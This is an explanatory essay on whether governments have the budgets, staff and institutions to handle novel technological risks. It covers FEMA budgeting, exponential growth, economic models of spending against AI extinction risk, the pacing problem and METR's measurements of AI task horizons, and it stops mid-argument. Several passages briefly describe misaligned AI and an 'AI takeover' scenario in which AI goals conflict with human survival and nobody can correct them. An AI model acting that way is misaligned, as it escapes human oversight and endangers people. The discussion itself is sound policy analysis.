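# Government Capacity for Novel Technological Risks: Budgets, Institutions and Exponential Threats

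## What government capacity, novel risk and exponential growth mean

Government capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides. Political scientists have long studied it to explain why some states can collect taxes and deliver services while others fail. More recently, people worried about new technologies have asked whether governments can handle dangers such as engineered diseases, attacks on the encryption that protects the internet, or the misuse of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Some of them think governments spend far too little on these dangers. Others think an exponentially growing threat will outpace a government whatever its budget, and a third group would rely mostly on markets, existing law and the resilience of society. Much of the argument depends on what people mean by "capacity" and "exponential", which are used more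 loosely in everyday speech than in technical writing.

### The parts of government capacity

*State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell 2017) defines state capacity as the strength of the causal link between the policies a state adopts and the outcomes it intends. If two governments adopt the same policy, the one with more capacity is more likely to get the result it wanted. This definition doesn't depend on whether the policy is wise or who controls the government. The paper uses an illustration that goes back to the sociologist Michael Mann, in which the Red Queen in *Alice in Wonderland* has one kind of power if she can order a beheading and another, which corresponds to state capacity, if she can actually hunt Alice down.

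Lindvall and Teorell also warn against a circular argument that they find in much of the earlier literature. If an analyst calls a state capable because it handled a crisis well, the analyst cannot then use that capability to explain why it handled the crisis well. Analysts can avoid this problem by assessing the resources a government has before the crisis. The three most important, according to Lindvall and Teorell, are revenue, a well-trained workforce, and information about the society the state governs. A state cannot simply buy the other two with revenue. Good administrative institutions take years to build, so a state has to accumulate skilled staff over time.

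Their list leaves out legal power. The political scientist Christopher Hood included it in an older scheme, which he later revised with Helen Margetts. IPPA's *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017) summarises the scheme as four basic tools of government: a central position in information networks, money, an organisation with people and equipment, and authority, meaning the legitimate power to command or prohibit.

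Together, the two lists give government capacity four parts: money, staff, information and legal authority. The US Disaster Relief Fund, which pays for most of the federal government's immediate response to hurricanes, floods and fires, is a good reason to count speed as a fifth part rather than only a result of having enough of the other four. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Disaster Relief Fund State of Play* (2026), the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) expected in February 2025 to commit about $70 billion to major disasters that fiscal year. It committed about $52 billion and ended the year with $8.4 billion still uncommitted. More than half of the shortfall was COVID-19 relief that the agency pushed into the next year. But for 16 of the other 31 large disasters still on its books, FEMA cited "review delays" in its own reports as a reason for lower spending,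 even though money was available.

A government can also have skilled staff but lack legal authority. One example is the US testing center, the Commerce Department unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that evaluates frontier AI. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, under a plan set out in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeat the 2025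 list almost word for word.

Those tasks include testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with the companies that build the models. A June 2026 executive order also gives the government a period of early access to certain frontier models on a voluntary basis, and forbids interpreting the order as a licensing requirement, according to The Washington Times (2026). Other agencies have other powers, but the center itself needs companies' consent to test their models.

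Its British counterpart, UK AISI, studies the most serious security risks from AI. It opened in November 2023 as the first publicly backed institute of its kind, according to Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. On 14 February 2025, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute's name was changing from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute.

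The parts of capacity can also fail separately within a single agency. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) attributes the US federal government's slow adoption of AI in its own work to causes including scarce technical talent, insufficient funding, convoluted purchasing rules and burdensome legal requirements. A bigger appropriation would address the lack of funding and might ease the talent shortage, but it wouldn't change the purchasing rules.

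### Why a novel risk is hard to budget for

A novel technological risk is a possible harm from a new technology for which there is little or no record of past losses. That missing record matters because governments budget for familiar dangers largely on the basis of past losses.

Floods show how this works. FEMA's *Expected Annual Loss* sets out the formula that the agency applies to 18 natural hazards:

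expected annual loss = exposure × annual frequency × historic loss ratio

Exposure is the value of what the hazard could hit, frequency is how often it strikes in a year, and the loss ratio is the share of the exposed value it is expected to destroy. Suppose a county has $2 billion of buildings on a flood plain that floods once every fifty years on average, and past floods destroyed 5% of the exposed value. The expected loss is $2 billion × 0.02 × 0.05, or $2 million a year. FEMA includes deaths and injuries in the calculation by valuing each death, or every ten injuries, at $11.6 million. Officials can compare the resulting figure with the price of a levee when they set a budget.

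The formula is harder to apply to an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a regional power grid. Analysts can still estimate exposure, because the number of homes and hospitals the grid serves is known, but they must leave the other two terms blank or guess at them.

Even for natural disasters, past costs guide only part of the budget. The Congressional Research Service's *The Disaster Relief Fund* (2025) explains that FEMA bases its yearly request for disasters costing under $500 million each on the average of the ten most recently completed fiscal years. It makes no forecast for new disasters above that size. In recent years it has included $2 billion for their immediate costs and told Congress that it will need extra money if any occur. Four occurred in fiscal 2024, adding more than $4.4 billion in unprojected costs. Most of the fund's money has come from these extra appropriations. This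 arrangement is tolerable for hurricanes, because money that arrives after the storm can still rebuild houses. It works much less well for harms that spread while legislators debate or that nobody can repair.

Familiar risks also have an agency responsible for them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, 6.7% fewer than the year before. NHTSA also works to reduce those deaths, and it can cite the trend when it asks for funds. With new risks, there is often no single office in charge. The OECD's *Implementing the Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks* compared how four countries handle risks that cross borders, are highly uncertain and could spread through whole systems. It found that the United States had no unified process for identifying such risks and connecting the findings to plans and budgets, and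 that no single office at the Department of Homeland Security was responsible for assessing risk comprehensively. In Israel, by contrast, one authority combines the threat assessments of many agencies into a single document, which binds every ministry once the cabinet approves it.

Funding also depends on who asks for it. Disaster victims live in particular districts and have representatives who speak for them. In the *FINAL FY27 DRF Appropriations Letter* (2026), members of Congress pressed for "robust funding" for the Disaster Relief Fund, citing recent hurricanes, wildfires and floods. Road safety has established advocates such as the National Safety Council, which counts deaths itself and, in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, promised to keep working for safety-focused policies. People also campaign about novel risks, but they have to argue from forecasts, and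 most of the people they hope to protect do not know they are at risk.

Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that societies can learn through experience to act together, but that rare catastrophes give them too little experience to learn from. Korea's new center for identifying emerging risks fits this pattern, since it grew out of reforms that followed the fatal crowd crush in Seoul's Itaewon district in 2022. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) adds that such risks are neglected because whoever pays for prevention gets only a small part of the benefit, and because voters seldom reward a politician for averting a disaster that might have happened decades later. When that essay appeared, US regulators had published no cost-benefit assessment of mitigating pandemics, preventing bioterrorism or regulating hostile or misaligned AI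 (AI whose aims conflict with those of its makers).

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King think that putting probabilities on catastrophes of this kind misleads everyone, and that people can talk about them only as stories. Phillips-Robins disagrees, using Milton Friedman's argument that people who refuse to state a probability still have to act, and they act as if they had one. A pedestrian at a crossing, for example, must either step out or wait. By the same reasoning, a finance ministry that allocates no money to a risk acts as though it were negligible. This seems right, but it does not show that anyone's estimate is good. Phillips-Robins accepts as much by asking agencies to defend their figures in writing when the probabilities are very low and the possible losses very large.

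Some risks are more novel than others. Records of losses from pandemics exist, but they are sparse and have long gaps. Losses from computer break-ins are much better documented, but those records may be a poor guide to break-ins that AI systems carry out at scale.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows linearly when it rises by the same amount in each period. It grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in each period, so it doubles at a regular interval, called the doubling time.

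Suppose a health ministry counts 100 cases in each of two outbreaks. The count rises by 100 a week in one and doubles every week in the other.

| Week | Linear: 100 more each week | Exponential: doubles each week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 300 | 400 |
| 5 | 600 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 102,400 |

The two outbreaks look identical after one week, and after two weeks an official could blame the difference on counting errors. By week ten, one outbreak is about 93 times the size of the other.

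A quantity that starts at N and has a doubling time T reaches N × 2^(t/T) after a time t. For modest growth rates, the doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth per period. Something that grows 7% a year doubles in about ten years, and something that grows 2% a year takes about 35. Exponential growth can therefore be slow enough to give a government decades to adjust, though people often use "exponential" to mean "fast".

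Under exponential growth, unlike linear growth, the effect of a delay depends on when it begins. If the ministry needs three weeks to act, the linear outbreak adds 300 cases whenever those weeks begin. The doubling outbreak adds 2,800 if they begin in week two and 89,600 if they begin in week seven. Vaintrob makes the same point about governments and AI, arguing that if progress is faster than linear, staying a fixed time behind means falling behind by a growing amount. The ratio stays constant, though, and in the doubling outbreak the ministry is always acting on a figure one-eighth of the true one. Whether that lag is tolerable depends on whether the harm has an upper limit and how near that limit is.

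Budgeting by past averages works badly under these conditions. FEMA's ten-year method based the fiscal 2025 request on costs from 2014 to 2023. If a hazard's costs had doubled every year, that method would have covered about 5% of its 2025 costs. It would have covered about 46% if costs had started at $100 million in 2014 and risen by $100 million a year.

No real quantity doubles forever. An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, and Vaintrob allows that progress in AI could reach a plateau. A doubling also does not always mean twice the harm. Infections are themselves a harm, but an AI model that scores twice as high on a test of ability may be no more dangerous, or far more than twice as dangerous.

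### The questions that divide the views

If governments lack capacity mainly because they lack money, legislatures can fix most of the problem by voting larger budgets, and the remaining disagreement is over how much to spend. But a government could double its spending and gain little if trained people, access to companies' models or legal powers are scarcer than funds.

People who want governments to build capacity early naturally assume that preparation improves results. That depends on leaders using a plan, a stockpile or a trained team when it is needed, and the COVID-19 pandemic is the closest thing to a test of whether they do.

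The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it, and exponential growth is its most severe form. Whether a government can act in time depends on the threat's doubling time and on how long the government takes to get from a usable warning to action that works. If a government needs six months, a threat that doubles every five years will have grown by 7% since the warning, while one that doubles every month will be 64 times as large.

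## The case that governments spend far too little

The economic case for spending more on novel risks starts from the value of a statistical life, a figure governments already use for familiar risks. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so economists put the value of a statistical life in that group at $10 million. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

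*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024) describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay, or look at what people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on wages, and European agencies on surveys. The US Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen. An agency that wants to require a new safety device multiplies this figure by the number of deaths it expects the device to prevent, then compares the result with the cost.

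*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this method to the possibility that advanced AI kills everyone. Jones, a Stanford economist, values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than US GDP per person, which is about $86,000. People could not pay that much in one year, but the risk threatens perhaps forty more years of life, and they could spread the payment. Over twenty years, it would come to 5% or 6% of GDP annually. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States faced a risk of death of about 0.3% and gave up 4% of GDP.

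### From willingness to pay to a budget

The $100,000 is willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to remove the whole risk. Real spending removes only part of a risk, and each further dollar usually does less than the one before. To allow for this, Jones models a single person who stands for the whole population and divides income between ordinary consumption and safety. Extinction, if it comes, comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and safety spending makes it less likely. The person should keep adding to safety spending until the next dollar would do just as much good as consumption. Jones rearranges that condition into a formula:

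s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, so the left side is safety spending divided by consumption. The elasticity, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk is δ, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

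Jones then uses numbers meant to be cautious. With an elasticity of 0.01, 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk only to 0.9999%. With a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and the best share of GDP to spend is also about 1.8%. Because the three terms multiply, halving any of them roughly halves the answer. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would raise v.

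The elasticity isn't constant, since it depends on how much people already spend. For the full model, Jones assumes that some of the risk can't be removed at any level of spending, and that the rest shrinks exponentially as spending rises. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and half of it is removable. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, which Jones describes in slides from August 2025 as a cut from 1% to 0.75%. The model's result is spending of 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, though this figure changes with the assumptions.

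| Change from the baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
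| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from zero to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was almost always exactly zero. That happens when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, because the danger is very small or spending does little to reduce it. Either lowering the baseline risk to 0.1% or making spending five times less effective is enough alone to reduce optimal spending to zero.

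Jones concludes from these results that spending at least 1% of GDP a year makes sense in most cases. For the United States that is more than $310 billion, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones. The slides call a third of that, about $100 billion a year, "straightforward to justify".

### What ten years of spending costs

The model's percentages fail a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $136,000 per person. This lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life, so the value-of-life method does not justify the spending.

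The problem appears to be the units. The model treats ten years as one period, so a 15.8% share means 15.8% of ten years' income, but it states the value of life in single years of consumption. It therefore counts ten years of safety spending as costing only one year's worth. Jones's opening sketch avoids this by dividing the $100,000 by the number of years. The 1.8% example has the same flaw if the spending lasts a decade, because it justifies 1.8% of one year's income in total, or 0.18% a year.

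If the model charges for all ten years of spending, the first dollar in the baseline case buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the ten-year risk exceeds about 2.4%, and at a 5% risk the best share is about 8% of GDP. The simulations use the original equation, so their averages are also too high.

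A weaker version of the argument holds even without the model. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,600 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, that is worth spending if it lowers everyone's chance of death by about 0.09 percentage points. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million, 0.06 points would be enough. Using the $10 million figure, someone who puts the risk at 1% would have to believe that roughly $3 trillion, spent over a decade, could remove about a twelfth of it. Many people would find that plausible, but it is a claim about how effective the spending would be, which can't be established from the value placed on a life.

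### A larger estimate and a smaller one

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach higher figures than Jones by asking how much a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would pay to eliminate the danger. Their calculation starts at an "AI takeover", when AI systems that outperform people at all economically valuable work begin to make society's main decisions. The economy then grows by 5% to 40% a year, but the AI's goals may conflict with human survival from the start, or go wrong later, when nobody can correct them. If the chance of immediate extinction is 1%, with a further 1% chance of extinction after fifty years, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever.

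This is a very large sum, although rapid growth makes it easier to bear. If growth is 30% a year and the planner is impatient, the sacrifice is about 18% of consumption, which delays each standard of living by about eight months. The planner is also buying complete safety. Growiec and Prettner have no equivalent of Jones's elasticity, so their figure is a ceiling on spending and can't serve as a budget.

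They describe the case of two 1% risks as consistent with the views of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks extinction very unlikely. That comparison is misleading because the 1% risks apply only after a takeover, and in the scenario that Growiec and Prettner built to match LeCun's estimate, the probability of a takeover is 0.5%. The overall chance of extinction in that scenario is about 0.01%, some 200 times smaller than the risk the planner is paying to avoid. A government deciding today doesn't know whether a takeover will happen, so it should be willing to pay far less than a planner who knows that one is under way.

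Their results also depend heavily on the planner's risk aversion. With growth of 30% and a 3% discount rate, a planner with a level of risk aversion they consider realistic would allow such AI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. A less cautious planner, whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, would accept a 45% chance. The spending figures are based on the less cautious planner and assume that nobody can halt AI development. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that it isn't obvious how individuals' measured attitudes to risk apply to the survival of humanity.

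Shulman and Thornley make a more modest argument, closer to how agencies work. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and take their probabilities for the next century mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade. Such an event would kill at least five people in nine, so these figures give the average American about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

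They then propose a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and suppose it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at only $7 million and discount the total at 7% a year for ten years, which leaves a benefit of $646 billion. With assumptions they consider more reasonable, the benefit is over twenty times the cost.

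This argument depends almost entirely on benefits to people other than future generations. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and the value of those years alone, about $517 billion, exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley leave future people out deliberately. Some advocates of longtermism, the view that people should be particularly concerned with how humanity's long-term future goes, argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent so many future lives. Shulman and Thornley object that this reasoning would also justify cutting pensions and medical care for a tiny reduction in the risk, and that no democratic government could keep voters' support while doing that. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, people would pay only about what their own safety is worth to them.

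The argument gives weaker support for spending on AI than it seems to, though. Most of the package pays for vaccines, protective equipment and disease monitoring, and AI safety and governance receive at most $10 billion. The pandemic measures also have independent support from the record of past pandemics, while AI has no comparable record. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have struck about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost.

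### Whose probabilities to use

All these calculations depend on a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and the available estimates are opinions. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The estimates that Growiec and Prettner collect from other people range from below 0.01% to above 95%. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, put the risk at 0.38%.

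In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025), Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lists reasons to doubt the survey, including overconfidence and the effects of question framing. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI, who complained that many of the questions were asked from an "AI-doomer" perspective. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes an AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them.

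Jones replies that nobody has to accept the high estimates, because a 1% risk already justifies large sums. In the interview with Gilson, Jones argued that even a risk that is "there and not zero" calls for action when life is so valuable. The model doesn't support that stronger claim, since its optimal spending is zero at a risk of 0.1%. Once the cost covers all ten years, a 1% risk doesn't justify spending either, unless spending reduces risk more than Jones assumes. The 2.4% threshold lies between the estimates of the superforecasters and those of the surveyed researchers, so whether the model justifies spending depends on which group a government believes. Such estimates also usually cover the whole century, and Ord's 10% over a century is only about 1% per decade.

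Lashkari suggests that a government unsure of the odds might plan for the worst case it considers plausible. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. It doesn't necessarily favor spending more, because a government can be just as unsure whether safety spending works, and in some of its worst cases the money achieves nothing.

### Whether the method suits extinction

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from risks of around 1 in 10,000. Jones applies that value to a risk a hundred times as large, but people who would pay $1,000 to avoid the smaller risk may not have $100,000 to avoid the larger one. The full model deals with this partly by assuming that each dollar of lost consumption reduces well-being more as spending rises.

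Extinction may also be worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Growiec and Prettner point out that when one person dies, others live on and have children, while nothing offsets the loss of everyone. On that view, a value of life estimated from workplace accidents understates the harm of extinction. Lashkari suggests that an AI catastrophe might instead kill nobody but leave people without work or concentrate power in a few hands. The value of a statistical life does not measure those harms.

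Official support for putting a price on lives saved has weakened, too. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine-particle and ozone pollution. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the agency said the dollar figures conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. An agency that takes this view of air pollution, whose health effects researchers can measure, would be unlikely to accept a dollar benefit for preventing extinction. W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method for valuing lives more than four decades ago, told Newsday that abandoning it would undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental rules. A government that refuses to value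 lives, like one that refuses to state a probability, still has to set a budget for novel risks.

### What the money would buy

Jones has no data on how well safety spending works. The assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk is a guess, and the simulations replace it with a range from no effect to almost complete success. Lashkari notes that the costs of fighting COVID-19 were well defined, whereas it is less clear what an investment against AI risk would involve. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a New York Times article, notes that Jones doesn't say how the money might be spent and cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on the problem in a year. Nobody can infer from projects on that scale what $300 billion would achieve.

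The best defense is that a government should begin with the cheapest useful measures, which may do far more per dollar than Jones's average. Shulman and Thornley do this with a list of specific proposals. Their assumptions imply that a dollar lowers an American's risk of death about seventeen times as much as in Jones's baseline, which is why their analysis supports spending at a risk of about 1% and the corrected model does not. Yet their estimate that the package would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is also a judgment. They defend it by imagining a large set of worlds like this one and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one out of every thousand. No experiment has tested that claim. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines (2026)* deals with the same lack of evidence by treating the productivity of safety research as unknown.

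In computer security, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed that, under broad assumptions, an organization should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on protection. This limits the budget even when the effectiveness of the spending is unknown. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the last weaknesses are the most expensive to remove. It isn't worth buying much protection that works poorly, and a little is enough when it works very well.

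The same 37% limit applies to the curve that Jones uses. In the baseline case, the removable part of the risk is an expected loss of $50,000 per person, so the limit is about $18,000, or about 2% of GDP a year for ten years. Jones's recommendation to spend at least 1% of GDP a year is therefore consistent with a 1% risk, but only if the spending reduces the risk effectively.

### Society's effort and the state's budget

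Even with a sound estimate of willingness to pay, a legislature wouldn't know how much to appropriate. Jones's model uses one person to represent everyone, so safety spending can include a company's research, higher prices or slower growth as well as taxes. The 4% of GDP in the pandemic comparison was likewise mostly lost economic activity. Lashkari adds that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, so it is hard to separate the cost of safety from the cost of having less AI.

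Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, shows how a society could give up a lot for safety while its government spent little. In Gan's model, an AI company starts by using 50% of its computing power for research to make its models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. A regulator can make it shift computing power to safety research from customers or from capability research. In one scenario, the regulator limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received over an 18-month period of rapid progress. Moving that computing power into safety research, with most of the effort early on, lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan presents these as results of a scenario built on judgments about risk, so they are no firmer evidence of effectiveness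 than Jones's numbers.

Jones would accept much of this but still sees a role for the state. Each AI company bears only a small part of the harm that a catastrophe would do, and each may reason that slowing down alone would achieve nothing because its rivals would carry on. They will therefore spend too little on safety, even if all of them would prefer that everyone spent more. Jones suggests taxing the specialized chips that train AI models and spending the revenue on safety research. The tax would fund this research through the public budget, whereas under a rule of the kind Gan studies, companies and their customers would pay for it. The government would need the legal power to impose such a rule and a way to check compliance. Gan notes that outsiders can detect and measure the use of computing power, but that distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder.

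## The case that exponential threats outrun governments

Estimates of what governments should spend on novel risks assume that governments with enough money can act in time. Many writers on technology doubt this because they think law and public administration cannot keep up. One of the best-known versions of this argument dates from 1980 and does not depend on exponential growth.

### From Collingridge to the "exponential gap"

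In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control". "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front). Once the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early knowledge is poor because a young technology is still changing, and its effects appear only after it is widely used and part of economic and social life. By then other technologies, businesses and habits depend on it. For example, a city whose suburbs and shops rely on cars can't easily give them up after learning that exhaust fumes damage lungs.

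According to *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), Collingridge criticized his own dilemma and proposed ways to keep a technology controllable. He favored decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. Faster growth makes the dilemma worse because it shortens the period in which people know enough about a technology to act and can still change it easily.

The business writer Larry Downes argues that social, political and economic systems change incrementally, while technology changes exponentially. Writers often cite his 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption* for this claim, but Selby (2010), in *Larry Downes, The Laws of Disruption*, traces it to a book that Downes wrote with Chunka Mui in 1998. Downes's explanation, which Morris quotes in a review also titled *The Laws of Disruption*, combines two regularities from computing. Moore's law, that the number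 of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, brings a stream of new applications. Metcalfe's law, that a network's value rises with roughly the square of the number of its users, helps those applications spread.

Downes mostly welcomed the result. Selby reports that Downes wanted governments to provide a few protections online and leave most other things to markets, with insurance and security software to deal with cybercrime. Selby warns that policymakers might find such proposals naive.

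In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) called this gap the pacing problem and treated it as a danger. Marchant, a law professor, gathered figures on how fast technology advances. The number of internet hosts rose from 213 in 1981 to about 542 million in 2008, doubling every 15 months. The cost of reading DNA fell 100,000-fold in a decade, halving about every seven months.

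For law, Marchant relied more on examples. One problem is that legislators write rules for the world as it stands. In 1990 Congress set increasingly strict requirements for states that violated the ozone standard of the time, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. When the agency changed the standard in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed. Marchant also argued that legal institutions were slowing down. US agencies have to produce more and more analysis to satisfy legislators and survive challenges in court, a trend that lawyers call ossification. In the Microsoft antitrust case, the appeals court noted in 2001 that it was judging conduct from six years earlier, which "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

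This evidence supports the claim that law is slow, but it doesn't show how fast the gap is growing. In the foreword to the same book, the philosopher Peter French predicted that the lag would grow exponentially if society allowed it to increase, but he gave no measurements. Marchant conceded that scholars dispute the extent and causes of ossification. His remedies included faster rule-making, laws that expire unless legislators renew them, and mandatory periodic reviews. More recently, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant recommended soft law for AI, meaning standards and codes that no government directly enforces.

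The technology analyst Azeem Azhar gave the idea its current popular name, the "exponential gap", in *The Exponential Age* (2021). The book concentrates on computing, renewable energy, biotechnology and 3D printing, according to Tech Brew's *Tech is improving at an exponential rate* (2021). In an interview that Microsoft (2021) published, Azhar defined an exponential technology as one that improves by at least 10% a year, compounded. New products also spread faster than they used to. The telephone took over 50 years to reach 75% of Americans and the smartphone took under ten, according to Baillie Gifford's profile of Azhar (2021).

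Azhar argues that institutions lag because they exist partly to keep things stable, which makes them resistant to change. In a passage quoted in Welcome to the Jungle's *Future of Work*, he adds that people have trouble grasping exponential change and that large organizations are hard to turn around. His examples of this lag, which Wladawsky-Berger reproduces from an article in *Wired*, include monopoly rules written for industrial companies and employment law that can't classify people who bid for work through an app. He proposes equipping institutions to adapt faster, and he told Microsoft that the European Union was balancing flexibility and firm limits well.

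None of these four writers concluded that governments are bound to fail. The stronger claim that states cannot manage exponential threats also depends on the premise that institutions cannot speed up enough.

### Three meanings of "exponentially hard"

People who call a threat "exponentially hard" to govern may mean that it grows exponentially while institutions grow linearly, that the harm from delay grows exponentially, or that each extra week of warning requires exponentially better detection. A few calculations show how the consequences of these claims differ. They use growth rates from Azhar and from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, but the calculations are not theirs.

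Suppose an outbreak doubles every week, and a health agency can prevent at most 1,000 infections a week by tracing contacts. At 800 cases, the outbreak would cause 800 more in the next week, and the agency could prevent them all. But if it doesn't act, an outbreak of 100 cases passes 1,000 in a little over three weeks, and from then on the agency falls behind even at full effort. Twice the staff would give it one more week to act. In general, doubling an agency's capacity gives it one more doubling time, which helps much more against a threat that doubles every seven years than against one that doubles every week.

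However, institutions may not grow linearly. Technology Liberation Front cites the economist Tyler Cowen's argument that modern transport and communications helped governments grow in the twentieth century. If an agency can use the technology that drives the threat, its capacity may also grow exponentially. But the US government has been slow to adopt AI in its own work, which is a reason to doubt that this will happen automatically.

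The cost of delay depends on the response delay, the time from the first usable warning to the moment when government action takes effect. If the response delay is L and the threat's doubling time is D, the threat grows during the delay by a factor of

2^(L/D)

A technology growing at Azhar's threshold of 10% a year doubles in about 7.3 years. A government that took 18 months to act after a warning would face a threat only 15% larger.

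METR's measurements of AI give a very different result. METR tracks a quantity called the time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR measures the length of each task by how long skilled people take on it. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. METR then has each AI model attempt the same tasks and estimates how the model's chance of success changes with task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance falls to one-half. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

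*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double five times during an 18-month delay, a 32-fold increase. The doubling time has shortened. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put it at 196.5 days for models from 2019 onward and at about 131 days since 2023.

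| What is growing | Doubling time | Size after 3 months | After 18 months | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technology at Azhar's threshold | 7.3 years | 1.02 times | 1.15 times | 1.6 times |
| Transistors on a chip (Moore's law) | 2 years | 1.09 times | 1.7 times | 5.7 times |
| AI time horizons, whole record to January 2026 | 6.5 months | 1.4 times | 6.9 times | 630 times |
| AI time horizons, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 32 times | 104,000 times |

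The table shows why a delay that is harmless for one technology can be ruinous for another. Its five-year figures are extrapolations, not forecasts, and the last one mainly shows how quickly they become absurd.

Warning time runs from the first detection of a threat to the point at which it does unacceptable harm:

warning time = D × log₂(harmful level ÷ detection level)

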